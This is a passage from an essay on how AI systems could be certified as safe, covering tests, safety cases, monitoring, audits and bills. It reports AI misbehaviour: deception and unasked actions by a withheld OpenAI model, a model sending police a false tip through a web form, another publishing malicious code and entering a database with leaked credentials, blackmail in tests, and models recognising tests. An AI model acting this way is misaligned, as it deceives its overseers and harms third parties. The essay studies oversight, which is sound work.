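The results for the advice conversations, in the last row of the table, are more encouraging. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, whereas in the test the AI has to act. Training on them still worked as well as the best of the other methods, with about a 28th of the data, and the resulting model also did better in the wider audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

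Documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, although the stories were not about blackmail. In one experiment a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in others the benefit lasted through later training. So good behaviour can carry over to situations unlike the ones in training, and the seventh premise is sometimes partly true. But we can't tell from the score on the original test whether the premise is true of a particular model, because the best training on similar scenarios and the advice training both brought that score to about 1%.

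A certifying body could ask developers whether their training data included scenarios like those in its tests, and have an evaluator inside the company check the answer. It should also keep some tests of a different kind, and give a result more weight when the developer has not trained for anything similar. Kutasov and colleagues similarly use tests unlike the training data to judge whether a change has worked.

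### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Tests can also stop the release of a bad model. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them first. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model was meant to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

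OpenAI gave up a product launch because of these results, so its tests must have measured something the company took seriously. If the model recognized that it was being tested, that did not hide the problem. This case is evidence against the view that safety tests of frontier models are worthless.

Tests are better grounds for refusing a safety label than for granting one, because a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. If testers catch a model deceiving them, they know that it can deceive people, even if it passes later tests. If they don't catch it, either it doesn't deceive or they didn't find the situation in which it does.

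OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A certifying body that had refused GPT-6.1 the label in September would have had to decide whether better results in November came from a real fix or from training aimed at the tests GPT-6.1 had failed. To find out, it would have needed to run new tests and examine the training.

### Safety cases, and METR's review of Anthropic's

Passing tests isn't enough to show that a system is safe, so a developer might also present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the Astra decision, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier training run using reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because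 new and complex behaviour appears at each level of ability and makes aviation's rigour hard to match. In November, OpenAI added in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it reviews a model before moving it from research to use by its staff, and again before release.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes close to a safety case. Its section on misalignment argues through eight numbered claims that the risk of catastrophe is low. One claim is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, and unknown to Anthropic, is very unlikely. Four arguments support it:

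- Earlier Anthropic models did not turn out to have such a fault.
- Experiments with deliberately bad training suggest that such a fault is somewhat unlikely.
- The training of these particular models was somewhat unlikely to produce one.
- Anthropic's alignment tests did not find one.

Other claims are that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. The report also lists possible weaknesses in the argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

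Unlike a test score, even one of 99.9%, this layout lets a certifying body work out how a new finding affects the case for safety. If someone proves that models recognise most alignment tests, a reader can see that the fourth argument loses most of its force, and can judge whether the others are strong enough without it.

But a safety case needs a critical reader, as a review for the non-profit evaluator METR shows. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment",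 and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR was similarly mixed on the report's section about AI systems that automate research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An earlier METR review (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

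A certifying body would be wrong to reduce such a review to a simple pass. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with much of the argument for it, and "the model isn't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe" is a reason that won't hold for long. METR's verdict would support a certificate for the July models but not for a more capable successor, even one that scored better on every alignment test.

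A safety case also depends on safeguards working as the developer describes them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It also notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its two reports. A certifying body would have to test that each safeguard is running instead of relying on the developer's description.

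### Secret tests, model internals and monitoring

New prompts for each round of tests prevent the crudest cheating. When a model is hosted, the developer's computers receive every test prompt, so to reuse a secret set, the certifying body would need an evaluator to confirm that the developer hadn't kept the prompts.

Given the Kutasov experiments, the certifying body should also keep some kinds of situation secret. If it drew 60 kinds at random from a long list and the system behaved well in all of them, the system could still fail in up to 5% of the kinds on the list, by the rule of three. That result would be much more useful than 10,000 passes in one kind of situation, but it would cover only situations that somebody has thought of.

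Secret tests are less fair, because an applicant that fails an unknown test can't easily challenge the result. The body could publish its list of hazards and the pass mark in advance, keep the scenarios secret until it replaces them, and then publish them. An applicant that failed could see its own results in confidence.

Studying a model's internal activity can provide evidence that does not depend on how the model behaves. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent recognizing a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of their tests. A laboratory could use such a measurement to give a good score less weight. But, as with OpenAI's measurements of emergent misalignment, researchers have to know what to look for, and nobody can yet inspect a frontier model and conclude that it has no dangerous tendencies. For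 now, a certifying body should investigate when an internal measurement is worrying, but count a reassuring one as only slight support for a pass.

Monitoring after release is the only one of these methods that observes real use. *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety* (Strigini and Fenton, 1996) says that nobody could soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software went into operation. A developer can make use of monitoring by releasing a new system gradually. If it sent 1% of 100 million daily conversations to the new version, it would collect 30 million real conversations in 30 days, as many as the laboratory would need to show a failure rate below one in ten million. A fault that occurred once in 100,000 conversations would do harm ten times a day, compared with 1,000 times a day under a full release.

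The numbers are reliable only if the monitor notices the failures, and it can easily miss them, as Anthropic's search for the hacking incidents shows. The company first scanned about 141,000 records of tests and found three incidents. That scan had overlooked a set of records, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including training runs as well as tests. A first pass flagged 9.2 million records that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. An independent body would struggle to repeat a search of that size without the developer's computers and records.

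A monitor can also miss failures that leave nothing suspicious in a conversation, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Deployers such as hospitals and law firms may refuse to let anyone read their conversations. The body would need reports from users and deployers to catch some of what automatic monitoring misses, and developers would have to pass those reports on.

A 30-day trial release also takes longer than the four weeks that some developers might leave between versions, so they would have to update less often or accept weaker evidence. The trial can't replace caution before release when the harm is irreversible, because even one failure would be too many. Developers also can't observe most conversations with a model they have published for download, so a certifying body would have to rely almost entirely on evidence from before release.

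## Certifying the company, its procedures or the assessor instead of the model

A certificate for a model soon describes a version few people use, and it covers only the kinds of situation testers thought of. A certifying body could avoid some of these problems by certifying the company, its procedures or the assessor instead. Arai and Jankovic, in *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps*, describe certification as an independent body's statement that an organisation or its staff, systems or products meet set requirements.

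A hospital that wants an AI assistant to summarise patients' notes could ask for a certificate covering the underlying model version, the assistant as a tool for summarising notes, the developer's procedures, or the assessors. The Bluetooth SIG qualifies products and recognises the laboratories that test them, but it doesn't certify how a chip maker runs its business.

### A model version, or a product in a stated use

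A hazard benchmark such as AILuminate checks one version's answers to a set of prompts. The result applies only to that version, so it no longer describes the service once the developer moves users to a new one. The hospital could infer that the tested version did well on those prompts, but not that the assistant summarises notes correctly, which the prompts don't test.

The Austrian scheme TRUSTED AI certifies a system for a defined use. TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, developed it with a software research centre in Hagenberg and the Johannes Kepler University Linz, and the three run a joint venture called TRUSTIFAI. According to the venture's press release, APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), assessors check whether the system has the quality its defined use requires, looking at performance, robustness, reliability, secure software development, data protection and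 responsible use. A company can begin with a first assessment, followed by a gap analysis and technical inspections, and finish with a certificate from TÜV AUSTRIA. The release mentions numerous projects but doesn't give the number of certificates.

A defined use makes the statistics much easier, because a hospital has thousands of old notes that can provide a realistic sample. If assessors picked 3,000 at random and found no serious error in the summaries, they could say with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that at most one summary in 1,000 contains a serious error. The result would hold as long as neither the system nor the notes changed much and staff used the assistant only for summaries, so the certificate wouldn't cover its answer if a doctor asked it for a dose.

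The Austrian scheme has a possible conflict of interest, because TRUSTIFAI also helps companies prepare for certification and one of its partners, TÜV AUSTRIA, issues the certificate. A careful buyer would want to know that different people did the advising and the certifying.

On 5 November 2026, the ratings firm AIQA Global launched a seal in the United States for products that contain AI, according to its announcement, *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026).

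### What the product has permission to do

A stated use also has to cover what the system may do without asking anyone. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the example of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model instructed to carry out example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, it used a form to send the police a false tip. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms. The police never read the tip because a filter marked it as spam.

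Brinsa, a consultant, argues that approval should apply to a particular combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls. An assistant that drafts an email for someone to review is much less dangerous than one that can send it, even if both use the same model. He wants assessors to review an agent again whenever it gains access to something important, such as a company's live database, even if its weights haven't changed.

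This would make certificates more accurate but also far more numerous. If 2,000 deployers each offered three sets of permissions, the certifying body would face 6,000 applications. It could reduce the work by defining a few standard classes of permissions, such as reading only, drafting for a person's approval, and acting alone. The developer would test its model once for each class, and a deployer would register under a class the model had already passed, much as an earbud brand registers under a chip maker's Design. The deployer would still have to test whether its assistant was good at the job.

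### AIUC-1 and the insurer's money

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that connects certification with insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, owns it. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Auditors check the company's controls, and testers attack the agent itself, so the certificate covers both a product and some of the procedures around it. The certificate lasts a year, as long as the agent has new technical tests every quarter. The owner also revises the standard every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, has used an AIUC-1 certificate to insure its agents.

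The link to insurance gives insurers a financial reason to want hard tests, because they have to pay the claims if they cover a badly tested agent. TRUSTe, by contrast, lost nothing directly when a website with its seal behaved badly. The public could reasonably infer from the coverage that an insurer thought the risk worth taking at some price. That is useful information about ordinary failures, such as an agent promising customers refunds they aren't entitled to.

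Insurance is much less useful for catastrophes, because policies have limits. If a policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether the agent does $10 million or $1 billion of damage, so it gains nothing from tests that would only reduce the damage from $1 billion to $10 million. Insurers also pay only when somebody makes a claim, and a person who never learns that the advice they followed was bad won't make one.

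### A company's procedures

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", the policies and routines a company uses to control its work on AI. The company must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any out. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may give harmful answers, and each company decides how much risk it will accept.

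ISO writes the standard, but private firms issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies check those firms. UKAS, the British accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate normally runs for three years, with a shorter audit each year in between. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services announced that it had received one, and Anthropic followed in January 2025.

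Under the rules for these certifiers, a company can't put the certification mark on a product or use it to suggest that the product itself has passed. The mark therefore can't serve as a safety label on an AI system. The public can infer from it only that the company had the required routines at its last audit and appeared to follow them.

### Good procedures and a dangerous model

The obvious objection is that a company with good procedures can still produce a dangerous model, and Anthropic's record since January 2025 supports it. In one of the hacking exercises that reached the open internet by mistake, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library. According to Brinsa, 15 outside computers installed it, apparently belonging to security companies that scan for such code. The model then used leaked credentials to enter one company's live database. Anthropic wrote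 afterwards, "Our pre-release auditing did not warn us." The company also took eleven months to notice a gap in its filters for dangerous requests.

The certificate could still be accurate, because auditors can confirm that a company tests its models before release without knowing whether the tests would find the worst faults. For example, a sycophantic GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's release procedure in April 2025 because no required test measured sycophancy.

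Defenders of procedural certificates can reply that procedures outlast individual versions. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o failure by promising a test for sycophancy, which would help with every later model. Its procedures also stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before release in September 2026, by which time a certificate for GPT-4o would have been useless.

A buyer could learn a lot from good information about a developer's procedures. Suppose one in 20 new versions is dangerous, and two developers each prepare 13 versions a year. The first catches 95% of the dangerous ones before release and the second catches half. The chance that a given version is dangerous and gets released is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% for the first developer and 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% for the second. Over 13 versions, the chance of at least one dangerous release is 1 − 0.9975¹³, or about 3%, for the first and 1 − 0.975¹³, or about 28%, for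 the second.

A hospital choosing between the two should prefer the first. But the hospital can't tell from the figures whether a particular version is dangerous, and auditors can't measure a developer's catch rate directly, because nobody has a full list of the faults the developer missed.

The reply also overstates how long procedures stay adequate. A company can follow the same written procedure for years while its models become too capable for it. METR's reassurance about Anthropic's July 2026 models, for example, rested mainly on the models' limited abilities. Procedural certificates for frontier developers would therefore need review on fixed dates and whenever a model gained an important new ability.

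### Graded audits of frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the auditing research institute AVERI and its collaborators, proposes deeper checks than an ISO audit. Outside auditors would get access to secret information about a developer's systems and practices, test its safety and security claims, and compare its work with relevant standards. The proposal has four levels of assurance. Audits at the lowest level are time-limited and rely on much of what the company tells the auditors. At the highest level, auditors would check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tried to deceive them. The proposal treats the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

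Grading the strength of the evidence is sensible, because a short visit and a year inside the company shouldn't lead to the same certificate. But the public could easily take "Level 4" for a better mark than "Level 1", when the number describes how thoroughly the auditors looked, not how safe they found the company. A developer could get a bad report at level 4 while a rival got a good one at level 1. A label would have to give the verdict before the level, for instance, "Auditors found no serious problem in a three-week review that relied partly on the company's own statements."

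### Britain's plan to certify assessors

Any of these certificates is only as reliable as its assessor. In September 2025 DSIT, the British science and technology ministry, published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan for the companies that check other organisations' AI. The ministry counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and valued the market at about £1 billion in 2024. Firms that independently check other companies' systems made up a fairly small part of it.

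The roadmap compared three ways of raising the quality of AI assurance. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), sets out the case for each.

| Option | What an assessor would have to show | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register individuals | Training, or skills and experience that meet a professional standard | Clients can see who is qualified, and staff get a career path | Few courses exist, and AI changes faster than qualifications do |
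| Certify processes | That a method, such as an audit for bias, meets a technical standard | It would quickly make methods more consistent | Small firms may not be able to afford it, and the standards could become outdated |
| Accredit firms | Competence, impartiality and consistency, in an assessment by UKAS | The firm gets a credible mark | Few suitable international standards exist |

The ministry chose to begin with individuals. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it treats process certificates and accreditation as longer-term goals. This is partly because both need technical standards that are still unfinished. The government had also seen the time and cost of cybersecurity certification deter many firms. Even for individuals, it thought a regulated professional body might be premature.

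Work since then has mostly been preparation. In June 2026, techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* announced a consortium chaired by BCS, the British professional body for computing. In its first year, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills needed for different assurance jobs, and list the information assessors need from their clients. A certificate would come later, probably for AI auditors first. techUK, a trade association, leads the group that represents industry, including companies that build AI and will need assessors to check it.

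Certifying individuals could help with the shortage of skill that techUK describes, but the Gujarat trial suggests that qualifications won't make assessors report honestly. The same audit firms reported pollution more truthfully when someone other than the companies they audited assigned and paid them, so they already knew how to take accurate readings. Britain's code of ethics will probably do little if companies keep choosing their own assessors. The list of information that assessors need could matter more, because even an honest expert can't judge a system without access to it, but clients may be free to ignore the list.

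A member of the public can infer very little from an assessor's certificate alone. It shows that the assessor is qualified, but the public still needs to know what the assessor found when evaluating the AI system.

### Licensed verifiers: the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create licences for the firms that assess frontier developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in committee.

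The bill separates two questions that an ISO audit tends to combine: whether a developer follows its own safety rules, and whether those rules are good enough. Each large developer would publish a safety framework, and a third party would check every year whether the company had followed it. According to King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, licensed "independent verification organizations" would assess whether each very large developer's framework, if properly followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. This partly answers the objection to procedural certificates, since a company couldn't pass by faithfully following weak rules.

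*The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) also sets rules for the yearly audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must get prompt access to the records, staff and systems it needs, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

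The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules for verifiers' licences. Its grounds for revoking a licence would include losing independence from the AI industry and using methods that new technology has made obsolete. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. It could defend itself by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate repairs that the developer failed to make.

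This last rule gives verifiers a strong reason to put the problems they find in writing. The Bluetooth SIG, by contrast, disclaims responsibility for how members' products turn out. The rule might also tempt a verifier to list every conceivable weakness, so that it could point to the right one after an accident. Regulators would need to penalise reports that bury serious problems among trivial ones.

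King likes the bill because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the law, so it can adapt as models change. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored California's SB 813, praises the bill for letting licensed verifiers compete and improve their methods. The weak point may be the government's capacity. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises how little the bill provides for the officials who would run the scheme. Those officials would have to judge whether a verifier's methods were obsolete, so they would need to understand frontier models about as well as the verifier does.

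### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of another federal bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft also requires outside evaluators, but they don't have to be licensed. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to report an imminent risk to it within 72 hours. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

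Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nat Purser of AVERI argues that a law that overrides many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

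Hashim also praises parts of the draft, including provisions on company security and on models that escape control that he considers better than the FRONTIER Act's. He thinks the draft's weaknesses come from the company's wish to protect itself after being targeted by an unpredictable government. That fear has some basis, because an official who can revoke an evaluator's licence could threaten to do so to get a harsher report on a company the government dislikes, or a kinder one on a company it favours. An independent licensing board with fixed terms, and a right of appeal to a court, would reduce this danger without letting evaluators approve themselves.

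Bullock's prediction fits the evidence from TRUSTe and Gujarat. But a licence might not be enough either, since the threat of disqualification didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest. Even with a ban on payment by result, an auditor can still hope for next year's contract, and under the FRONTIER Act developers would still hire the firm that does the yearly audit. Random assignment and repeat tests would do more to keep auditors honest than either bill's rules on payment.

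After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, gave an early outline for legislation that includes testing, auditing and evaluators who work inside each company.

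### Certification at the Dublin summit

The Irish government convened an International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026, two days before the draft leaked. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind described that year's hacking incidents as "early warning shots" (The News International, *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'*, 2026). He also called for an international body to set standards for safe AI (ABC Color, *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro*, 2026). According to Brinsa, Hassabis wanted certification to keep up with new technology and to be only as strict as the perceived risks require.

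Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that AI needs "real and effective safety standards" that people can trust, like those in other industries. He also told companies to get over their aversion to regulation. He made these remarks in speeches, not as commitments, and the reports don't mention any agreement on what a certificate should cover.

Brinsa replies to Hassabis by asking who "we" are. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have already disagreed about the results of one hacking exercise, and if a certificate had depended on those results, somebody would have had to decide whose interpretation counted. The institute also can't be sure of seeing the evidence. Brinsa cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without giving the institute access beforehand, for reasons Anthropic hasn't explained. An international body would have the same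 problem unless its members could require access.

### How the four certificates compare

| What the certificate covers | After an update | In a novel setting | Independence | Clarity to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model version | Expires when the developer replaces the version | Weak evidence | Good if someone else assigns the testers and repeats some tests | Fair if the label names the tests and the date; poor if it just says "safe" |
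| A product in a stated use | Needs new tests, which can be short for a narrow use | Doesn't apply outside the stated use | Depends on who pays; an insurer has money at stake | Good, because buyers know what they want the product to do |
| A company's procedures | Survives most updates, but not a large jump in ability | Some help, if the company looks for new dangers and responds quickly | Often weak, since the company hires its auditor | Poor, because people may take it as approval of the product |
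| The assessor | Unaffected, until the assessor's methods become obsolete | Little direct help | Depends on who can revoke the certificate and who assigns the work | Very poor on its own |

The longest-lasting certificates give a buyer the least information about the system they will use, so a certifying body can't solve the problem of updates just by labelling the company instead of the model. The working group whose report Arai and Jankovic describe recommends joint certificates based on assessments of both a management system and a product. For the hospital, this would mean checking the developer's procedures once a year and the note-taking assistant after every change that could affect its summaries.

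If the developer retrains the model, the product certificate doesn't yet cover the new version, but auditors may already have confirmed that the developer tests every version and can restore the old one within a day. If those procedures miss a fault, the hospital may find it by testing the model on its own notes. These safeguards aren't fully independent, because a developer that has become careless may also supply poor information about its updates, and the hospital might not know that it needs to test again.

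A joint certificate would still not cover every use of a general assistant. A company that sells such an assistant to the public has no list of notes to sample and no single task to name. For these systems, the body could publish test results for the model, audit the developer, and license the assessors, but reserve the label for products with a stated use. Many of the largest developers' consumer products would then carry no label, and the developers would probably resist that, because the word "safe" would help sales of those products most.
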